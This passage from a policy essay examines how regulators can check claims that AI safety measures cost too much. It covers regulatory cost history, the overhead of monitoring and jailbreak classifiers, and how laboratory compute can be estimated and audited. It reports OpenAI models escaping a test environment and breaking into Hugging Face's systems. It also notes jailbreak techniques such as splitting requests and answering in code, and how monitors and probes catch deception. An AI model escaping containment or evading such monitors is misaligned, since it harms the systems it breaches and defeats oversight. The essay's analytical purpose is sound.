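This probably happened with CFCs, the refrigerants and solvents that damage the ozone layer. In 1986 no company had the technology to produce the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially, but since 1991 most new American car air conditioners have contained it. Someone could truthfully have said in 1986 that the substitute was unavailable, and still have been wrong to predict that it would stay unavailable. However, delay does not guarantee lower costs. The US vehicle inspection programme ran far behind its 1992 deadline, and inspection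 and repairs still cost substantially more than EPA had predicted.

### Shortages that were real

Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) summarised nine new case studies, most of them chosen through competitions for research proposals. Their 34 comparisons of predictions with outcomes showed a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. However, one rule cost far more than EPA had expected because the market could not supply what the rule required.

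The Renewable Fuel Standard requires minimum quantities of biofuel and uses tradable credits to enforce them. Lade, Lin and Smith used the credit price as an upper limit on what the rule added to wholesale fuel prices. In both 2013 and 2014, the credit price exceeded EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400%. Speculation accounted for some of this, but average prices were also well above the estimates. The researchers blamed EPA for overlooking delays in the advanced biofuel industry and in the infrastructure for delivering the fuel, and for treating oil and biofuel prices as more predictable than they were. Credit prices fell after EPA announced that it would reduce the required quantities.

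A warning that the fuel would not be ready on time would have been correct, even though most such warnings about other rules were too pessimistic. The Illinois audit requirement also depends on a young industry growing on schedule, and a legal deadline can encourage that growth but not guarantee it.

Substitutes can also be available but work badly. After EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb, farmers switched to the alternatives the agency had expected, but these were far less effective than it had predicted, and EPA allowed aldicarb again in some places. Similarly, a developer might find plenty of firms willing to test its model but none able to do it well.

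A real shortage can be recorded as an overestimate of cost. In its 1978 lead standard, OSHA assumed that smelters would adopt new technologies. Those technologies made little progress, and the only US smelter using one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. Employers relied mainly on hygiene and protective gear, which cost less, and as of 1994 exposure still exceeded the legal limit. Harrington and colleagues count OSHA's total cost estimate as too high, but a claim in 1978 that the technology was unavailable would have been correct.

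### Methyl bromide

The cost studies assess predictions years later, whereas the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a procedure for judging claims of shortage before granting relief. This procedure is the fullest precedent for reviewing such claims under an international restriction. It covers methyl bromide, a pesticide that growers use on soil and harvested crops. The United States ended production and import of it on 1 January 2005, except for permitted uses such as those the treaty calls "critical".

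According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a country seeking an exemption must determine that a lack of methyl bromide for a specific use would significantly disrupt a market, and that users have "no technically and economically feasible alternatives" that are acceptable for health and the environment and suitable for the crop. A general statement that farmers need methyl bromide would not meet either condition, because it wouldn't show how much harm a shortage would do or whether farmers could do without the chemical.

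American growers apply to EPA, and the US government reviews their applications and decides what to request. A technical committee under the treaty reviews the request and makes a recommendation. The countries in the treaty then decide, and EPA issues a rule that allows the approved amount. According to EPA, each round takes up to three years. This would be too slow for most claims about AI, since a developer may have replaced the model before the process ends.

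Under rules published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the committee must classify a request as "unable to assess", rather than accept or reject it, if the country has had the chance to supply more information and there is still too little to judge. The committee must also explain what was missing. An AI regulator could easily adopt the same rule, and honest claimants would then know what information to provide next time.

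EPA's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* records that the United States requested 19.5% of its 1991 level of methyl bromide for 2009, to cover 15 crops or uses including tomatoes and strawberries. This was less than in earlier years, partly because alternatives had reached the market. According to the EPA page on the following year's request, about 90% of what the United States had requested since the programme began had been granted.

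That figure could mean that the American claims were mostly sound, or that the reviewers were lenient. The US government had already reviewed the growers' applications, so the weakest may never have reached the committee. But a government has some reason to be generous when reviewing its own farmers, and under the treaty's test the requesting country first determines whether a use is critical. Sensitive negotiations also followed. A UNEP meeting report describes two rounds of informal talks before an extraordinary meeting at which the exemptions were a key issue.

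Countries also had to account for their existing stocks. The rule for 2010 in the Federal Register includes a calculation of stocks left from before the phase-out and a section on how to treat unused material carried over from earlier years. Without this accounting, a claimant could build up a reserve while claiming a shortage. The AI equivalent is to count idle and reserved chips before granting relief.

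The critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide lasted a long time. EPA was still authorising critical uses for 2016 (*Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*), and the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel was still reviewing countries' requests in 2024 (*Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues*). Some uses may have been that hard to replace. But an exemption also weakens the incentive to look for a replacement, so how long it lasted is poor evidence that the original shortage of alternatives was absolute.

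### The cost of the EU's AI Act

Claims about the cost of AI rules are newer. One of the first big disputes was over a July 2021 forecast by Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the European Union's proposed act would cost its economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. ITIF's summary, *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), said that the figure drew on the European Commission's impact assessment and other analyses. The estimate left out harms that the Center considered unquantifiable, such as entrepreneurs moving abroad.

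Most of the underlying numbers came from a study that another think tank, CEPS, had led for the Commission. In September its researchers replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused their numbers. They had estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system. They believed Mueller had multiplied that percentage by an upper estimate of all AI investment in Europe from 2021 to 2025.

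CEPS had two objections. The main requirements applied only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets into a school, and its study assumed these were 10% of the total. The 17% figure applied only to companies that did none of the required work already, and most would be doing some, such as checking that their systems were accurate.

The first correction alone cuts the cost from €31 billion to €3.1 billion if high-risk systems account for 10% of spending as well as 10% of systems. With the Commission's range of 5% to 15%, the cost is between about €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. The second correction would lower these figures further.

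The two sides also disagreed about costs for small companies. In a press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller said that a typical small or mid-sized firm deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. It suspected that Mueller had added €330,000 and €71,400 to get €401,400. A firm that already had a quality management system would pay less, and the requirement to have one applied to companies that provide high-risk systems, not to those that only use them.

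CEPS was defending its own work, and it acknowledged that others could reasonably challenge the 10% assumption. But its criticism of the multiplication doesn't depend on the exact share. Anyone could check that criticism by asking which systems the law covered, which is the same as checking N, the claimed need, before arguing about supply. Nobody can yet say whose total was more accurate, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

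### Choosing a starting presumption

The share of past predictions that were too high can serve as a base rate, the starting probability that a new prediction is too high. Among agency estimates, that share was 40% in the budget office's study and 63% in the study by Harrington and colleagues. It was 100% among the estimates Hodges examined, which came mainly from industry. A claim from an AI developer or its trade association is more like the estimates Hodges examined, so an assessor has good reason to start out sceptical of the figure.

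There is less reason to doubt that any shortage exists. A company that predicts a cost of $100 million and then spends $60 million has overestimated by a wide margin, but it may still have struggled to comply. None of these studies counted how often companies said compliance was impossible and then complied.

The record also leaves out scarcity claims that persuaded officials to drop a rule. As Simpson notes, nobody can measure what a rule would have cost if the government never issued it, so those claims are never tested. Economists also tend to study rules that interest them. Eight of the 25 rules in Harrington and colleagues' sample used economic incentives such as tradable permits, although such rules were rare, and the agencies overestimated the cost of seven of those eight. A safety measure that dictates one method of testing would give developers less room to find savings than an incentive-based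 rule would.

Strong evidence about the case at hand should outweigh the base rate. An assessor might start by assuming that only one claim in five is genuine. If the more demanding search in the earlier example, where the assessor set the fee and the criteria, then failed, the probability that the claim is genuine would rise from 20% to 69%.

A sceptical assessor will still reject some claims of shortage that are true, and some shortages will appear only after the rule takes effect. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends letting companies choose how to comply, and notes that regulators often include an escape hatch in case costs turn out much higher than expected. A safety measure could grant such relief only when a measurable condition is met, such as the price of an outside evaluation passing a level fixed in advance. Developers would then gain less from predicting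 a shortage, because relief would depend on what evaluators actually charged.

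## How much compute a safety measure needs

An assessor that grants relief only when a safety measure's resource use passes a fixed level needs a way to quantify that use. For compute, the usual metric is overhead, the extra compute a safety measure uses as a share of the compute used by the activity it covers. If a model uses 1,000 chip-hours to answer questions and a filter uses another 50 to check the answers, the filter's overhead is 5%. Whether the laboratory has enough compute for the filter depends on how much of its work consists of answering those questions, so an overhead figure is of little use until the claimant says what it is a percentage of.

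### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced new safeguards, including much wider monitoring of what its models do. OpenAI put the monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and said it varied substantially between workloads.

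The monitoring was compulsory for reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results) and evaluations, if they involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also compulsory for any inference in which Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, used tools. Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use much more compute. The overhead therefore depends on how often the detectors raise an alarm, which is probably one reason it varies.

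The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. Without that share, outsiders can't work out how much compute the monitoring uses. The Next Web also reported that a spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers.

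Some press reports misstated what the 20% was a percentage of. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* said AI companies were devoting 20% of their resources to alignment problems, although the article itself explained that OpenAI had not said this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described a 20% burden on "aspects of training", which is closer but still too broad, because the figure applies to inference compute. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts, which is inference, and the developer then uses the results to adjust the model. If generating the attempts takes 70% of a run's compute (an invented figure), monitoring them adds 14% to the run's compute. The 20% figure is also unrelated to OpenAI's older promise to give a safety team 20% of its compute.

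OpenAI has expanded the monitoring since August. Its system card for Astra reported extending it to all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment, "with significant compute cost". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the monitoring covered frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings. The spokesperson's assurance about customers was based on the compute being for internal research, so it may not apply to this later monitoring.

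### Converting overhead into a share of the fleet

An assessor can turn an overhead into a share of all the claimant's chips, its "fleet", by multiplying three numbers:

share of the fleet = overhead × share of compute spent on inference × share of that inference monitored.

If a laboratory spends half its compute on inference, and monitoring takes 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, then monitoring a tenth of the inference takes 1% of the laboratory's compute (0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10). Monitoring all of it takes 10%. The 20% figure comes from OpenAI, and the other inputs are illustrative.

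For the laboratory with 100,000 chips in the earlier example, 1% is 1,000 chips and 10% is 10,000. At $3 per chip-hour, these cost about $26 million and $263 million a year. The laboratory had 3,000 free chips, enough to monitor 30% of its inference. If a regulator required it to monitor all its inference, it would have to move another 7,000 chips from other work, and the shortage it claimed would be an allocation shortage.

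"Inference" in the formula has to include the attempts that models generate during training and testing, because OpenAI's monitoring covers them. A laboratory's accounts may list that work under training. If the claimant and the assessor classify it differently, they will get different answers from the same records.

The formula also assumes that the extra chips come from elsewhere and the monitored work continues at full size. If the chips come from the monitored work itself, every six chip-hours of work become five of work and one of monitoring, so the work shrinks by a sixth, or about 17%.

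An average overhead can hide large differences between types of work. If monitoring added 10% to the compute used for nine tenths of inference and 110% to the compute used for the remaining tenth, the average overhead would be 20%, but that tenth would account for more than half of the monitoring compute. A regulator that wanted to monitor only that tenth, perhaps because it was the most dangerous, would badly underestimate the compute needed if it used the average. A claimant should therefore give a separate overhead for each type of work.

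Expressing the cost per person sometimes helps. OpenAI has reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges customers. A 20% overhead on $600 is $120 a day. The real cost to OpenAI is presumably lower, since it doesn't pay retail prices.

### How quickly an overhead can fall

Anthropic has published compute figures for two versions of another safety measure, its Constitutional Classifiers. These are models that screen conversations for "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help, for instance with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced them, described the additional compute as "moderate". Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* put the increase at 23.7% for the original version and about 1% for the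 new one.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described how they reduced the compute their classifiers need. They gave each design's compute as a percentage of what the previous generation used. The table's third column converts these percentages into shares of inference compute, assuming the previous generation had the 23.7% overhead.

| Design | Cost relative to previous generation | Implied overhead | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
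|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 23.7% | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150% | 35.6% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.005 |

The final system's overhead is 3.5% of the old system's, or about 0.8% of inference compute, which roughly agrees with Anthropic's figure of 1%.

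The compute required rose at first, then fell. The old system checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers got past it by hiding a request in harmless-looking pieces or having the model answer in code. A classifier that read both together was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. The researchers then put a smaller classifier in front, so the larger one examined only about 10% of the traffic. They also moved to newer classifier models and made the software more efficient. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model already produces as it generates an answer.

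Probes take very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma model takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

A short formula explains most of the last saving. If every exchange goes through a cheap screen and only some go on to an expensive check, then

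overhead = cost of the screen + share escalated × cost of checking everything.

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated 10% of traffic, so the pair used 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times the compute of running the large classifier on everything. The probe used almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, so using it in place of the small classifier brought the total down to about 0.055. That is a reduction of about eight times, the same as the researchers reported.

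An assessor can use this formula to question a claimant. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's October system also starts with probes, but its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, go straight to a reviewing model, so probes save no compute on that work. Elsewhere, OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes have passed, so the escalated share is always at least 5%. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, says the company is still studying whether probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI could lower its overhead by dropping the random checks, but it would lose a way to find what the probes miss.

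Overhead figures should therefore come with data on how well the safety measure works. Cunningham and colleagues reported both, and the design that needed the least compute was also the hardest to break, although the attackers did not face exactly the same questions and rewards in every test. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two other versions, Terra and Luna, according to Diario TI. It acknowledged that part of the difference arose because it had tuned the instructions for Sol. It published no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety a developer would lose by using a monitor that needs less compute.

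The percentage of compute that the classifiers add also depends on the model they are used with. Anthropic gave its 1% figure for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0 but ran its month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A classifier that adds 1% to the compute needed to run one model would add 5% for a model that needs a fifth as much.

### How long a claim stays valid

The inference overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year. Suppose that in February 2025 a regulator had given a developer a three-year exemption from using such classifiers because they added almost a quarter to the compute needed for inference. The figure would have been correct, but the exemption would have lasted about two years after the main reason for it had gone.

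A developer asked for its overhead halfway through this work could also have truthfully given the figure for the 36% design, which added more than 40 times as much compute as the final one. An assessor can guard against this by asking what the developer has already tried, such as running a screen that uses little compute before the full check, or reusing the protected model's own calculations. If it has tried neither, its figure is for a first attempt and may overstate the compute the measure needs. Before the new system, Anthropic's Alignment Science blog had reported that its best method of reusing the model's calculations added only as much compute as one more layer of the model.

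One laboratory's success with one measure can't establish how quickly the compute needed for safety measures falls in general. The classifiers detect fairly well-defined content, whereas OpenAI's monitors must detect deception, unauthorised access and attempts to cheat on tests, sometimes across long sequences of actions. OpenAI may also have already made the easiest reductions in compute, since its system was using detectors that need little compute when it reported the 20% figure.

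The total compute used for monitoring can rise while the overhead falls, because developers monitor more of their inference. If OpenAI's overhead fell from 20% to 10% but the monitored share of inference grew from 10% to 60%, monitoring would take 3% of the illustrative laboratory's fleet instead of 1%. A sensible exemption would therefore be short, perhaps six months, and the developer would have to measure the overhead and the monitored share again before renewing it.

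### What an evaluation costs

Monitoring runs for as long as the model does, but an evaluation before release has an end, so chip-hours and weeks describe it better than a percentage. A search turned up no developer that has published the full cost of its pre-release evaluations in either money or chip-hours. An assessor has to build an estimate from the parts:

chip-hours = tasks × attempts per task × hours per attempt × chips per attempt.

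In a hypothetical test, a model attempts each of 500 tasks 20 times, using four chips for two hours per attempt. The test needs 80,000 chip-hours, which cost $240,000 at $3 each. With 5,000 chips, the laboratory could finish in 16 hours. Testing ten successive versions of the model would cost $2.4 million.

The safety measure in the earlier example needed 3.6 million chip-hours, 45 times as many as this set of tasks. A real evaluation could be that large, but the claimant should be able to say which of the four numbers makes it that large. The claimant should also state the period, because five per cent of the fleet for a month is only about 0.4% of the fleet's chip-hours for the year.

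Published figures for related work give some sense of scale. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but cautions that the true total is unknown. At $3 per chip-hour, that would buy 1.3 million to 5 million chip-hours, equivalent to using the whole 100,000-chip fleet for 13 to 50 hours.

Apart from compute, safety measures mostly need labour. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that attackers spent 1,736 hours trying to break the final classifier system, about 43 working weeks for one person. A laboratory that says evaluations take too long may have plenty of chips but too few people to run the evaluations, in which case more compute would not help.

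### Delay and fixed costs

A developer can accept every figure so far and still object that compute is the smaller part of the cost, because a safety measure may delay a model worth far more than the compute. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives this objection some support. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and did not restart a large run it had also put on hold until 28 August. A later pause in training its most advanced models lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research.

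If 30,000 of the illustrative laboratory's chips stood idle for two weeks, the laboratory would waste about $30 million of computing, which is more than a year of monitoring at 1% of the fleet would cost. Any revenue lost through a later release would add to that. This is close to a worst case, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs and other research during its pause, so many of the chips were presumably used for other work.

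The cause of the delay also matters. OpenAI stopped mainly to repair the isolation of its research systems after an attack exposed their weaknesses. A developer that builds its safeguards before a run starts might not need to stop at all. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's monitors run alongside training without delaying it. A claimant that predicts a delay should state which step has to wait and for how many days. The assessor should record those days separately from the chip-hours, because extra chips shorten a queue for computing but do not speed up a security repair.

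Small developers complain instead about fixed costs. Designing, training and attacking a monitoring system before using it costs about the same however many customers a developer has. If the system costs $5 million to build and adds 1% to inference costs, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on inference pays $15 million in the first year, an overhead of 1.5%. One that spends $20 million a year pays $5.2 million, an overhead of 26%.

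The small developer in this example has a good case for help, but not necessarily for an exemption. It could buy monitoring from a larger company or share a system with others, and Cunningham and colleagues have published much of their method. The regulator could also exclude small firms, as Illinois does. The largest laboratories can't fairly make the same argument, so the assessor should have every claimant separate fixed costs from those that grow with use. A trade association that quotes the 26% for all its members would overstate the cost for the largest about seventeenfold.

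### Repeating the measurement

OpenAI and Anthropic both measured their own overheads, and neither was asking for an exemption. OpenAI was explaining a slowdown it had chosen, so a high figure could have made it look serious about safety, while a low one could have reassured investors. Anthropic was presenting a new method and had a reason to make its overhead look small. The ICLR conference published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but conference reviewers do not normally rerun a company's production system. These figures are therefore also company claims, though there is no particular sign that they are wrong.

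A developer's figure for compute overhead can be roughly checked from outside the laboratory. Processing a token takes a model about two operations per parameter, an approximation that Cunningham and colleagues also use. If the reviewing model has a tenth of the parameters of the model it watches and reads each token once, the overhead should be around 10%. A developer that reports 40% should have to explain why. It may have a good reason, such as a reviewer that reasons at length or rereads the whole conversation at every step.

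To measure the overhead properly, an assessor needs access to records. The assessor would take a random sample of jobs of each type, because a claimant that chose the jobs could pick those that take the most compute to monitor. For each job, the assessor would add up the chip-time of the monitored model and, separately, the chip-time of every detector, reviewer and investigator that examined the job. The overhead is the second total divided by the first.

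OpenAI may already have part of the necessary system. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every OpenAI research job that uses a model must request a unique identifier from a central service called Control Room, which checks the identifier whenever the job asks the model for output. OpenAI built the service to stop dangerous jobs, not to count compute. But if it attached the same identifier to the monitors' work and recorded the chip-time that work used, an auditor could work out how much compute was used to monitor each job.

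Logs can be incomplete, so the assessor should also test a sample directly. It could have the laboratory run the monitors over recorded activity, on the same kind of chips, and measure the compute they use. The recordings must come from ordinary work because an artificial test with too many suspicious cases would trigger too many compute-heavy investigations. Anthropic's trial is a useful model. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it ran the new classifiers on real traffic as a "shadow deployment" and recorded how much of it they would escalate or refuse.

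The share of inference that the laboratory monitors needs a separate check, because an error in it changes the result as much as an error in the overhead. Outsiders with enough access can do this. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how two people from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI's systems, largely estimating what fraction of its agents' inference the company monitored.

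The assessor can then estimate a range. If the measured overhead is between 15% and 25%, inference takes 40% to 60% of compute, and the laboratory would have to monitor half of that inference, the measure needs between 3% and 7.5% of the fleet. A laboratory with 10% of its chips free could comply even at the top of that range, while one with 1% free would have to move chips from other work even at the bottom. More precise measurement could change the decision only for a laboratory whose share of free chips falls within the range.

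## How much compute a laboratory has and how it divides it

To work out how many chips a laboratory could spare, an assessor needs to know how many it has and how it uses them. Outsiders can estimate the number from electricity use, spending, chip purchases and satellite images. They know much less about how a laboratory divides its compute, and very little about how much goes to safety.

### Estimating the total

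Laboratories use several kinds of chip, so an estimate needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses "H100-equivalents". Epoch divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 chip. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures what a fleet could do at full speed, and Epoch does not estimate how busy the chips are.

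The best evidence of how much compute OpenAI has is its disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this figure into a number of chips. The first step is deciding what the figure covers. Epoch thinks it probably covers only the power drawn by computing equipment, but allows a 10% chance that it also includes cooling and other building services, which would mean fewer chips.

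How much computing OpenAI can get from 1.9 gigawatts depends on which chips it has. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network equipment. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. So 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at about that time. It estimates that OpenAI has 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 1.25 million and 2.19 million.

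A second method starts from what a laboratory pays for cloud computing:

H100-equivalents = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100-equivalent hour × 8,760 hours in a year).

Epoch estimated that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on compute and paying about $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent. Dividing the spending by the price gives 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 145,000 to 298,000. The same method gives 1.64 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025, 6% below the estimate from electricity. For OpenAI at the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, compared with 384,000 from electricity, so the close agreement a year later may be partly luck.

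Google and Meta own most of their chips, so Epoch starts from what they have bought. It estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, give or take about 17%. About 3.4 million of these were in operation, and the rest were in transit or awaiting installation. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, could use 46% of the compute in operation, with a range of 32% to 67%. The estimate for DeepMind is much less certain than the one for Google, mainly because nobody outside the company knows how it divides its chips. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but some of that half runs DeepMind's models for corporate customers.

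The table gives Epoch's estimates for the five developers it covers.

| Laboratory | Main evidence | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Range relative to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | −28% to +26% |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chip purchases | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | −36% to +61% |
| Anthropic | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | −29% to +44% |
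| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chip purchases | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | −39% to +64% |
| SpaceXAI | Company statements about its data centres | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | −8% to +24% |

The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI may have had an incentive to make a competitor look behind, so Epoch widened the estimate's range.

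### Satellite images and permits

Satellite images can help estimate a company's compute when it discloses neither its power nor its spending. AI data centres produce so much heat that most have large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI identifies the type of unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove. It then subtracts a small amount for heat from lights and power supplies to get the power of the computing equipment, and converts that into a number of chips.

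Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google site in Omaha and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit indicated. The method is usually less accurate. Product specifications suggest that an estimate of cooling capacity could be twice or half the true figure. When Epoch compared the method with other evidence, the method's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. Epoch expects 80% of its estimates of a site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.4.

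Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no visible fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Permits are a useful check on a data centre's power capacity. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs a permit that lists their number and power. Many operators install enough generators to run the whole site, although this is becoming less common at the largest sites. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch found six sources for each building's total power, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts, and judged 147 the most reliable.

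Rental agreements are often secret, so even a perfect estimate of a site's compute would not show which laboratory uses it. Epoch's survey of data centres also covered only about 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Adding up the known sites is therefore likely to underestimate the compute of a laboratory that rents from many providers.

### What an assessor can do with a rough total

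Even a wide range can be good enough to check a claim of scarcity. Suppose OpenAI said it did not have 5,000 chips for a set of tests. That is about 0.4% of the lowest figure in Epoch's range and 0.2% of the highest, so the claim would be false if it meant OpenAI's whole fleet. OpenAI could still say that every chip was committed, and an outside estimate can't disprove that.

For a measure whose compute needs grow with the laboratory's work, such as monitoring, the laboratory's total compute hardly matters, because the assessor can compare the percentage of chips the measure needs with the percentage that are free.

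The assessor also has to exclude compute that the laboratory does not control. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch notes that the developers may be unable to move those chips to research. Including or excluding these chips could change the estimates for the two companies by 10% to 25%.

Estimates also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. An assessor who used end-of-2025 figures to judge a claim made a year later would probably badly underestimate how much compute both companies had.

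### What company accounts add

Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering gives a partial breakdown of its spending on compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion, or 27%, went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, accounted for at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use.

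Anthropic also wrote that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". This claim of scarcity is more credible than one in a lobbyist's letter because investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, but a company selling shares also benefits from telling investors that demand is strong. If customers lacked compute while two thirds of the spending went to other uses, at least part of their shortage came from how Anthropic chose to allocate its compute. That choice may have been sensible, since research produces the models Anthropic will sell later.

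The contracts in the filing help an assessor judge what Anthropic could do if a regulator required more testing. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the chips. Moving those chips to safety tests would add nothing to the minimum bill, but Anthropic would have to give up the work they were doing before. When demand exceeds its capacity, Anthropic buys short-term compute, usually at a higher price per unit. This suggests that it can often get more chips at short notice if it is willing to pay, though not necessarily as many as it wants.

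Accounts give precise amounts of money, but not the number of chips or the share that goes to safety. Anthropic uses one pool of compute for all its work and did not disclose how it decides the split.

### The records that would show the division

A laboratory's computers record most of what an assessor would want to know. A program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips, and its logs can show who asked for chips, how many they asked for, how long they waited and how long each job ran.

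In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to turn such logs into a public report. They designed it to verify that companies were slowing down AI development, but most of it would also work for checking scarcity claims. For every job, a company would record the chip-hours, the chip type, the dates and the user or account responsible. It would sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and other research. It would also estimate how much compute was idle, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check.

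In Dean and Larsen's made-up example report, 7% of compute is idle. For the imaginary laboratory with 100,000 chips, that would be 7,000 chips, more than the 5,000 the safety measure needed. The laboratory might not be able to use them all, because some would be spares kept to replace failed chips and others would be in racks that engineers were still installing. An assessor should ask how many idle chips are in each group.

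Records of refused requests would show how the laboratory ranks safety work against other work. Suppose executives refused 60% of the safety team's requests for extra compute and 20% of other research teams' requests. They might have had good reasons, but they would need to explain the difference, especially if usable chips were idle on the days of the refusals. A low refusal rate is weaker evidence, because a team that expects to be refused may stop asking.

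The labels are the weak point, because a laboratory can exaggerate how much compute it gives to safety by classifying ordinary research as safety research. Dean and Larsen suggest describing about 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute in that group were mislabelled, an auditor who could recognise wrong labels would have a 96% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45%.

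Sampling also misses work that never enters the logs, such as jobs on chips rented through another company. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company were trying hard to cheat, but nobody has tested that figure in practice. If it means 6% of total compute, the error could be larger than all the compute a laboratory allocates to safety research.

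### The Superalignment pledge

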